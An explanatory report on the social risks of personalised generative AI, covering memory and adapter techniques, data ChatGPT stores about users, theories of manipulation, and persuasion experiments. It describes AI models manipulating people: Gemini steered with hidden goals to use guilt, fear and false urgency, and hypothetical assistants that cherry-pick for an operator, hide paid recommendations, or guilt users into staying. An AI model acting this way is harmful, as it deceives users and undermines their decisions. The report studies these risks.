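# Social risks of personalisation in generative AI: manipulation, misuse at scale and unequal access

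## How a general model is fitted to one person, and why it is cheap

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The best-known kind, the large language model, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly after every wrong prediction. Few organisations have the money, hardware and text for this. The network can then continue any passage but follows instructions poorly, so the developer trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output. After that the weights stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones.

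Personalisation means fitting a general model's behaviour to one user, using what that user has said, done or revealed. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a change from p(next token | text so far), which an ordinary language model computes, to p(next token | text so far, user). The most likely answer to a question can therefore depend on who asks it. Information about the user can enter through the text the model receives, its weights, or a separate program that chooses among candidate answers.

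### What counts as personalisation

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, defined a personalised model as one that learns from one person's feedback on its outputs. That definition now looks too narrow, since chatbots learn about their users without asking for ratings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* counts any feature that adapts to an individual's preferences, behaviour, history or context as personalisation, which fits current products better. It also distinguishes personalisation from personality, so a chatbot with the same moody character for everybody has a personality but isn't personalised.

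Customisation means fitting a model to a task, field or organisation. Kirk and colleagues pointed to Hugging Face, a public repository that in early 2023 held more than 140,000 models, including versions for medicine, law and content moderation. Customisation is sometimes hard to distinguish from personalisation. A novelist who trains a model on her own books for her own use is personalising it, but a stranger who trains a model on the same books to imitate her is customising it, however personal the data, because the novelist is not the user.

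Some kinds of personalisation carry much greater risks than others. Knowledge personalisation retains facts, such as which algebra topics a pupil has mastered in a tutoring program. Preference personalisation changes the manner of answers, for example by making them shorter or less formal. Value personalisation adapts to a user's ethics, religion or politics, which can change the substance of an answer. Kirk and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that defaulted to Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like; a value-personalised system might start from the user's own customs. They see little danger in giving users full control over tone and style, but a good deal more in doing so for political outlook. A stored fact can belong to several kinds at once. "Vegetarian", for example, may record a taste in food or a religious duty, and software can save it without determining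 which.

### The ways to adapt a finished model

The table runs roughly from the cheapest method to the dearest.

| Method | What changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Only the text the model receives | A sentence or two |
| User profile | Only the text | A description of the user, typed in or compiled |
| Memory with retrieval | The text, drawn from a growing database | Past conversations |
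| Adapter | A small set of added weights | A set of examples and some training |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Examples, plus hardware to train and store the whole model |
| Reward model for one user | The scores that rank or train answers | Ratings from many people first, then a few from the user |

Prompt-based methods cost almost nothing beyond the extra text, and a provider can make every answer on its service more or less personalised by editing a paragraph. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) prints two sets of instructions for the same list of stored memories. The milder set has the model use a memory where it is clearly relevant and ignore unrelated ones. The stronger set includes the instruction "Always look for ways to connect the query to the user's known context".

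*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that methods that involve training can overfit to one person's quirks, use much more computing than prompting or retrieval, and need substantial data from each user, which is often scarce. This helps to explain why memory is the form of personalisation most people encounter. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory.

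### One question through a memory system

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, includes an example in which a diver asks what to buy to use TTL, a form of automatic flash metering, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping list and left the diver to check compatibility, but with memory it named the diver's camera, housing and flash units and recommended a particular trigger.

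Following the question through Mem0, an open-source memory framework, shows how the camera gets into the answer. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured Mem0 in detail. ChatGPT uses a different system to do the same job.

1. Extract. A small, cheap model goes through old conversations in short segments and writes out standalone facts, such as the make of the camera.
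2. Store. A second model converts each fact into a list of 1,536 numbers, arranged so that facts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a database keeps them.
3. Retrieve. The software converts the new question into a list of the same sort and pulls out the 20 closest facts.
4. Insert. It pastes those facts into the prompt along with the question.
5. Answer. The main model, whose weights have not changed, responds to the combined text.

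The retrieval step limits the system because it may never find a very important fact that has little in common with the wording of the question.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested such a memory system on 500 conversation histories of about 101,600 tokens each, roughly the length of a novel. Extracting the facts from each history was a one-off cost of a little over four cents. Each question after that cost about $0.0013, against $0.0293 for sending the entire history along with it. Because providers discount repeated input by 90 per cent, the memory system became cheaper overall only after about ten questions. It answered 49 per cent of questions correctly, against 82 per cent when the same model received the full history. The system kept information about a user's lasting traits and habits better than details of what had happened. On a different test, of whether answers fit those traits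 and habits, the gap was only about seven percentage points.

In 2024, ChatGPT's memory saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI says the current version works in the background across many conversations, combines what it finds, and revises it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers.

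### The adapter arithmetic

Fine-tuning uses examples to teach a model behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt, such as a house style or the shorthand of a trade. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each copy is a 350-gigabyte file. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter.

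A weight matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA requires the change to be the product of two thin matrices, one 4096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4096. Their product is also 4096 by 4096, so it can be added to the original, but training has to find only 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the full matrix. The 8 is the adapter's rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that an adapter has rank × (inputs + outputs) numbers, compared with inputs × outputs for the full matrix. For a square matrix, the adapter's share is twice the rank divided by the width, so at a fixed rank it shrinks as models get wider. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the share for a rank-4 adapter is less than 0.07 per cent.

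An adapter of rank 8 can change the matrix in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task rarely needs more, and on their tasks a rank of one or two was enough. Their GPT-3 adapter took up 35 megabytes. A hundred such adapters and the original model they share take up 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The ten-thousandfold reduction applies only to storage, though people often quote it as if it covered everything fine-tuning requires. The memory needed to train GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is still far beyond a home computer, and training ran only about 25 per cent faster. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on work at Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that LoRA needs about 67 per cent of the computing used in full fine-tuning to perform equally well. Models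 that perform equally well may still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a finding about models tuned one way may not hold for models tuned the other.

Storage matters most for fitting a model to individuals, because a provider with a million users could not keep a million full copies. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters (small sets of weights added to a shared model) at once, and reports that people had by then made hundreds of thousands of them for language and image models.

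### Learning one person's taste

A reward model is a second model that scores answers the way human raters would. Developers use the scores to train the main model or to pick the best of several drafts. They normally pool everyone's ratings, which averages away tastes that few raters share. *LoRe* (2025) instead learns a set of basic scores once from many people and uses the same set for everybody. It then weights those scores differently for each user, using a short list of numbers.

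Suppose a system rates answers on two basic scores, brevity and warmth. Fitting it to a new user means estimating two numbers, the weights that user gives to each score. Answer A scores 0.8 higher than answer B on brevity but 0.2 lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 2 for brevity and 1 for warmth, A leads by 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4, which the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.4), converts to an 80 per cent chance that the user prefers A. For a user with weights of 0 and 3, the lead is −0.6 and the chance drops to 35 per cent.

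Fitting a general model to one person takes little data. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a few dozen ranked pairs of answers sufficed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces the effort by showing a new user the pairs about which the current estimate is least certain. A provider that already holds a user's messages may not need to ask that user anything. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a ranking model that used a user's past writing and no ratings. On three sets of reviews, it matched the best of the rival methods that factorise the reward score, though another rival that used ratings scored very slightly higher. The test measured word overlap with reference text, which is an imperfect guide to whether a person likes an answer.

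Adaptability, data efficiency and personalisation are different properties, though this work makes them easy to confuse. Adaptability is how readily a model takes on a new purpose, data efficiency is how few examples it needs to do so, and personalisation is fitting a system to a single user. A legal publisher that trains an adapter on a hundred thousand judgments relies on adaptability, with plenty of data and no particular user in mind. A memory system that draws on two years of a user's chats is personalised without any change to the model itself. The distinction matters when deciding which technique is responsible for which harm. For example, someone who wants ten thousand fake product reviews needs an adaptable model but doesn't need it to have a memory.

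### How a system comes to know its user

Users give a system some information directly, through settings, uploaded documents or conversation. The software also records information such as when a user abandons a chat or where their IP address is located; the Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a voice assistant that adopts an English accent for a user in London. It infers the rest. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting as many user attributes as possible from a transcript. The model must give each attribute a confidence score, from 0.9 or above for what the user clearly stated down to 0.1 for what is "very speculative but plausible". If a later step drops the scores, the model's guesses look the same as what the user stated.

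In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The users had obtained their data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated it. The data included 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the users. ChatGPT created 96 per cent of these entries without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching the preceding message for words such as "remember" or "save", so they would have missed requests in unusual wording, though hardly often enough to change the result. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

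Fifty-two per cent of the entries contained psychological information, meaning desires, intentions, emotions or beliefs. Desires were by far the largest group, and they include simple preferences as well as larger hopes, such as one user's wish to make meaningful changes in his life. Some entries are more intimate, such as one recording a user's loneliness. The researchers counted 28 per cent of entries as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition and 7 per cent as belonging to its specially protected classes, chiefly health, although OpenAI says it trains the system not to save sensitive details unprompted. The language model that classified the entries agreed with human annotators 93 per cent of the time on the psychological categories but only 74 per cent on personal data, so the 28 per cent figure is less reliable.

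The entries ChatGPT stored about users were mostly accurate. Judged against a user's full history, 77 per cent restated or paraphrased what the person had said, and 4 per cent had no support. The rest were errors with some basis in what the person had said. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana.

A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), covered 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and found that 95 per cent were created without a command. The two samples have little in common, so the similar results are reassuring, though both studies relied on keywords. Zaman and Hoque also found passing complaints recorded as lasting facts. For example, a question about a cough became an entry describing a persistent cough. They classed 41 per cent of entries as health information,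 but most of this was background such as age or occupation, and 82 per cent of all entries got the lowest possible privacy-risk score. Both studies examined the older saved memories. Now that the background process creates memories, it matters much less who started an entry.

A model can often infer users' demographics even after the messages that state them are deleted. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in the same four countries, removed messages in which users stated their demographics, and had an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) guess those demographics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.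 For gender and country, the first 5 per cent of a history was typically enough. Country was the easiest to guess, partly because Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese. Stronger models exist and would probably score higher.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to guess that users who discussed technical topics were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women as women, about half of the Pakistanis as Pakistani, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as belonging to that age group. A service that personalised on such guesses would expose users who fit the stereotypes and misjudge everyone else.

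### Paired benefits and risks

Kirk and colleagues drew up their taxonomy in 2023, before the large chatbots had memory. They compiled it from what was known about language models, recommender systems and social media, so it lists things that could happen, and they called it a first version. It usefully pairs each benefit with a risk that often comes from the same mechanism. For example, people can more easily become dependent on a more helpful assistant, and they tell more secrets to a more sympathetic one.

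| Level | Benefit | Risk on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency | Effort: unpaid work of giving feedback |
| Individual | Utility | Addiction and over-reliance; homogenisation and bias reinforcement |
| Individual | Autonomy | Essentialism and profiling |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism; loss of privacy |
| Societal | Inclusion and accessibility | Access disparities |
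| Societal | Diversity and representation | Polarisation |
| Societal | Democratisation and participation | Malicious use |
| Societal | Labour productivity | Labour displacement; environmental harms |

The 2024 revision made respect for a user's values a separate benefit, weighed against the risk of reinforcing bias, and did not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. Both versions discuss who should set the bounds, and the earlier one does so using three tiers of rules.

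The rest of this report is mainly about two of the societal risks, malicious use and access disparities. In this taxonomy, malicious use includes large-scale abuse, fraud, disinformation, and political or commercial persuasion, which covers most of what people fear from personalised systems. The report discusses polarisation through an individual risk that contributes to it, which is that memory may make an assistant more likely to agree with its user. Labour displacement and environmental harms are risks of AI in general more than of personalisation.

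The worry about these two risks rests on three premises: adaptation is cheap, it can serve any purpose, and its benefits go first to those who have data and money. If all three hold, there is reason to expect more abuse and wider gaps unless somebody intervenes.

The costs above support the first premise, although only the last step is cheap. A memory of someone's conversations costs four cents to build once another party has paid for the model. The second premise is true mathematically, since a rank-8 adapter has the same number of parameters whether it serves a tutor or a swindler. Whether it holds in practice depends on how well a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning and whether text fitted to a person influences them more than ordinary text would.

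The third premise is in tension with the first, because cheap things tend to spread. ChatGPT's background memory did spread, but it reached paying subscribers well before free users. OpenAI introduced it in 2025 and could not offer free users a version it considered good enough until 2026, after engineers had cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been.

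## How manipulation differs from persuasion

An assistant that stores facts about its user can use the same facts to explain a choice in terms she understands or to exploit her fears. Deciding whether personalised systems manipulate people therefore requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers do not agree on one.

### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scheme that Google DeepMind later used in its experiments. It treats persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, which real attempts often mix. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body.

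The table applies the main terms to a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug.

| Term | Meaning | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Explains the trial results and the side effects |
| Manipulation | Exploiting mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making | Makes the patient feel guilty about worrying his family |
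| Deception | Manipulation that plants a false belief | Invents a cure rate |
| Coercion | Applying a threat or incentive that the person cannot reasonably resist | Threatens to use force |
| Nudging | Changing how the options appear without removing any | Writes the prescription in advance and lets the patient decline it |

The clause about damage to decision-making is essential to the definition of manipulation because everybody relies on mental shortcuts, such as treating a loss as worse than an equal gain, and almost any effective message engages one. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, influence can damage decision-making in two ways. It can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter reason by stirring up an emotion that the person notices but that conflicts with their judgement.

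Their definition is based on what a model's output is likely to do and does not mention intention. This suits software, because a program that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones bring users back could arrive at a guilt trip that no employee wrote or wanted. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, and others would blame a designer who took too little care. Testers can at least read the output, even when there may be no intention behind it.

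Nudges can be persuasive or manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) accept nutrition labels, which help people think, but regard placing healthy food at eye level as plausibly manipulative because it exploits a bias that diners do not notice. They add that this placement may still be justified.

### Three rival accounts

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, according to whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery or as a kind of pressure.

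Susser and colleagues hold an influential version of the first view, that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally exploits a person's weaknesses in a way that the person does not notice and could not easily notice. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, which is why those who later discover a manipulation feel played. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are a problem for this view because they are usually obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence. That reply seems strained, since a guilt trip often works on a person who recognises it.

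Widening the first view to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. It would classify health campaigners who print graphic pictures of smokers' lungs as manipulators, along with anyone who dresses up for a job interview.

The trickery view goes back to papers such as *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996). It holds that a manipulator tries to make another person's mental states fall short of certain standards: a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. This covers Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and groundless jealousy, and the guilt trip that produces more guilt than the offence deserves. The view has trouble accounting for plain nagging, which need not give anyone a false belief or an unfitting emotion.

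On the pressure view, a manipulator makes refusal difficult but not impossible, and nagging is the central example. This view explains little about misdirection, which involves no pressure.

Some philosophers call an influence manipulative if it uses either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle has more recently argued that both produce mistakes, because the tricked person adopts a faulty belief or feeling and the pressured person acts against her own better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary. All these views count a chatbot that lies for gain as manipulative, but they differ on chatbots that plead openly and on chatbots that say only true things but choose them carefully.

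### What personalisation adds

El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself and consider some of it a duty. Someone who argues in technical language the listener cannot follow is not rationally persuading her, and a person with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for resting that apply to her. But personalisation also makes manipulation more effective, because a user prone to anxiety, for example, is easier to frighten.

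Most people share certain biases, such as being swayed by the first number they hear. Susser and colleagues worry more about weaknesses specific to one person, which used to be expensive to discover. They imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisement appears only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. They argue that even an advertisement containing only a name and a telephone number would be manipulative, because of who sees it and when. Chatbots with memory already hold this kind of personal information, as Dash and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

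The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will serve as well as a good one. This is a better test of manipulation than whether a speaker chose a true argument because it would work on the listener, since good teachers do that too. A teacher who learns that an example is misleading drops it, however well it works on the class, while a manipulator keeps it and so makes a true argument only by luck.

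The political theorist Keith Dowding asks persuaders to appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to accept a reason, so for AI the question becomes how the system selects its arguments. If a company rewards a model only for changing people's minds, the training does not favour good reasons over bad ones that work equally well. The company could also reward accuracy and the inclusion of important counterarguments, and the model might be just as personalised.

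### Four hard cases

A user who worries constantly about her health asks an assistant about an operation that one patient in ten does not survive. Some evidence suggests that patients choose surgery more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die, so either true statement will influence her. If she is more frightened than the odds warrant, the survival figure brings her feelings closer to the facts, and using it is not manipulative on the trickery view. If the assistant leads with the deaths in order to sell her a different treatment, it is exploiting her anxiety. Some influence is unavoidable because one figure has to come first, but that does not justify exploiting her. Noggle makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by comparison with a passenger on a packed train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but may not shove a rival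 out of the door. Giving both figures would avoid most of the problem.

In a second, harder case, a user says she cares about carbon emissions and regional jobs, then asks about a proposed high-speed railway. The assistant's operator wants the line built. The assistant replies that fast trains use less energy than cars or planes and bring business to the cities they connect, but leaves out the large emissions from construction. Everything it says is true and answers a concern she raised. El-Sayed and colleagues nevertheless list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, and the omitted fact bears directly on her concern about emissions. A barrister also presents one side, but the jury knows which side and can discount for it, whereas this user thinks she is getting advice. If the assistant had told her it was making the operator's case, the same selection of facts would be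 ordinary advocacy.

Another case is a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, that responds to a user's goodbye by begging him to stay because it will be lonely. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be hidden, so on their account this open plea is at most a failed attempt at manipulation, unless the user doesn't realise that it serves to keep him online. The pressure view counts the plea as manipulation because it makes leaving unpleasant. The trickery view does too if AI systems have no feelings, as El-Sayed and colleagues maintain, because the user's guilt then rests on a false belief. It seems right to call the plea manipulation, which counts against requiring secrecy.

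In the fourth case, an assistant recommends a product without revealing that the seller paid for the recommendation, as in an experiment with sponsored books that a later section describes. There is no pressure, and every claim about the product may be accurate, so the only problem is the secrecy. The user falsely believes that the assistant chose the product for her benefit, which makes this manipulation even if she likes what she buys. Susser and colleagues object on similar grounds to advertisements disguised as ordinary posts, because readers who do not recognise an advertisement do not apply their usual scepticism about advertising.

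### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which means that a person ends up worse off. A buyer steered towards a product by a hidden sponsor has suffered process harm even if she likes the product. Outcome harm can occur without manipulation. In one of their examples, a system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and he develops an eating disorder. Advice to count calories may help one user and injure another who is already underweight.

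Susser and colleagues consider process harm the more fundamental of the two. A well-meaning manipulator who secretly gets a man to eat better and exercise improves his health, but leaves him unable to understand why he changed. They allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a manipulated person may still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who thinks a technology reduces autonomy should test the claim. That seems fair, since a definition can establish that an influence is manipulative, but we need evidence to know how much it damages someone's capacity to run her own life.

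Testing only for manipulative techniques or only for harmful outcomes will miss cases of the other. Searching transcripts for guilt trips and threats will not detect honest advice that goes badly. Measuring whether people changed their minds will miss failed manipulation, and it will not distinguish people persuaded by a good argument from people who were tricked. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

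### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure both. They used Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 participants online, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

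Each participant first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on whether police should use live facial recognition, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements to prefer. The researchers then randomly chose a direction and tried to move the participant's view that way. About a third of participants read information cards, and the others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. In the non-explicit condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In the explicit condition, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

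Afterwards, participants gave their view again and received two offers. One was to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser. The other was to give up or risk part of a small bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The table gives the share of participants who moved or acted as the researchers intended, calculated from the published counts. Odds ratios against the cards are in brackets. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or leaning the assigned way and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Flipped" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

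| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55%* (1.39) | 56%* (1.46) |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46%* (1.83) | 49%* (2.10) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* (1.25) | 40%* (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42%* (3.53) | 49%* (4.76) |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62%* (3.05) | 65%* (3.44) |
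| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60%* (1.38) | 62%* (1.52) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50%* (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55%* (1.42) |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Odds ratios can make a change look more dramatic than it is. The largest, 4.76, corresponds to a rise from 17 to 49 per cent in the share of people who moved, which is a little under three times as many people rather than almost five.

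Conversation had its greatest effect in finance and very little in health, where the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. The health cards took the form of focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain this result. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. In every domain, participants' actions changed less than their opinions.

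The cards were as one-sided as the model, so the comparison is between a biased conversation and biased text. No group talked to a model that argued openly for a declared position. Some of the effect, especially in finance, may therefore come from being able to ask questions rather than from manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues rightly warn against applying results from one country to another, but they have not shown that Indians are more or less susceptible to AI manipulation. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 tests. For example, they were more willing to act on policy and health, although their existing views strengthened less. British and American participants differed in only five of the 12 tests in the published table. But these tests pooled the conditions, including the cards, so they do not separately estimate how far the model moved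 people in each country. They show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole exercise, which also used different policies and sums of money in India.

To measure process harm, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the user's surroundings, such as the news media
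- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

At least one instance of manipulation appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. In separate conversations with simulated users, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent when the model was instructed only to help the user decide.

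### Why more cues did not mean more success

The model used cues more than three times as often under explicit steering, but in the policy experiments its success rates in the two conditions differed by at most four percentage points on any measure, and none of the differences was significant. Explicit steering produced significantly more movement on three of the eight measures in finance and health, but nobody counted cues in those domains.

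One reason is that some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. A model might also appeal to guilt mainly when a participant is already resisting, in which case the appeal would not be the cause of the failure.

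A second reason is that the outcome measure counts every change of mind, including those produced by good arguments. The list of cues is also narrower than the concept of manipulation, as it omits cherry-picking and flattery, which El-Sayed and colleagues list as mechanisms. The assistant in the railway example would score zero. On Susser and colleagues' account, the non-explicit condition was already manipulative because the model concealed its goal. The experiment may therefore have compared two forms of manipulation, one of which its detector could barely pick up.

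The detector was also unreliable on borderline replies. It was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples, but only 57 per cent accurate on a set of mostly borderline ones. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is probably real, but there is little reason to trust the exact rates.

King (2026) announced the study for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and described the danger as AI altering thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". The outcome measure does not distinguish such changes from others. The researchers chose the direction of influence at random, so a participant who moved her money from the risky fund to the safe one counted as a success, as did one who did the reverse. They could not ethically cause real harm, and with a few dollars at stake it is hard to know how people would behave with their savings.

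The model also followed instructions in both conditions. The results are therefore evidence of what an operator with a hidden purpose could get Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since superseded, to do. They are much weaker evidence of what a model does when nobody asks it to manipulate. The model could adapt to what participants said during the conversation, but it had no profile or memory of them, and Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised manipulation to future work.

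## Whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive

In Google DeepMind's experiments, a chatbot changed people's opinions without knowing anything about them beforehand. A profile or memory of the user makes a difference only if it increases that effect. Advertisers and political campaigns have long assumed that it does, and they pay for microtargeting, the practice of choosing or writing a message to suit the known traits of a small group or one person.

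In experiments with language models, the measured effect of tailoring a message depends on what researchers fit the message to and what they compare it with. One team reported that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuading people, while another put the gain from personalisation at 0.43 of a percentage point. These results seem to conflict badly, but the two figures measure different things.

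### What a message can be fitted to

Suppose a city wants to win over a 58-year-old nurse who opposes a charge for driving into the centre. A writer who knows only traits such as her age, job or personality might stress cleaner air for her patients. A writer who knows her current opinion, say 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, can tell that she needs convincing but not why. A writer who knows she opposes the charge because no bus runs after her night shift can tell her about a night bus or an exemption, which nobody could reliably think to do from her age and job alone.

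Fitting a message to someone's traits depends on a theory of what older people, or anxious people, respond to, while answering their reasons does not. People also answer each other's reasons in any ordinary argument, so experimenters find it hard to keep this out of the comparison group.

Tailoring can help only if people differ in which argument persuades them most. If one argument is best for everybody, even a perfect profile of each reader adds nothing. But if argument A moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 6, and argument B does the reverse, sending everybody A produces an average shift of 8 points, and sending each person the better argument produces 10. A profile that picks the better argument only 60 per cent of the time produces an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 points, which is a fifth of the possible gain.

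### Messages fitted to traits

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reports some of the most favourable evidence. In four studies, ChatGPT wrote messages about products and politics to suit people's psychological profiles. Of 33 tests of whether matching changed attitudes or intentions, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. The tests are not independent, because they come from only four studies, but luck is still a poor explanation for so many significant results. Matz and colleagues add that the influence could be unprecedented because people see hundreds of adverts a day. That assumes the effects add up, which they may not, because rival advertisers can tailor their messages too.

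*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), describes two other experiments that had different results. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase political adverts to suit readers' personalities and found the new versions slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details. Its messages were persuasive, but no more so than those it wrote without the details.

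*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for adverts tailored to personality. In a study of 400 people, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line adverts for an imaginary phone, aimed at people high in openness (curiosity about new ideas) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Open people rated the advert aimed at them 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everybody else. People high in neuroticism rated theirs slightly lower than others did, though that difference could be chance. Each comparison was between groups of people rating the same advert, so the study cannot establish that tailoring worked, and open people may just like phone adverts more. A second study, with 800 people, used general principles such as expert endorsement instead of personality, and participants chose the AI-made advert over the human-made one 59.1 per cent of the time.

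In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity and showed each person six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were tailored to the reader's own group, some were tailored to an opposite group and some were generic. GPT-4.5 wrote half of them and people wrote the rest. Participants received a real ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or share among the charities.

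In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus and generic posts 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same both times, so the gain in the second experiment must have come from the new human writers, the new participants or chance.

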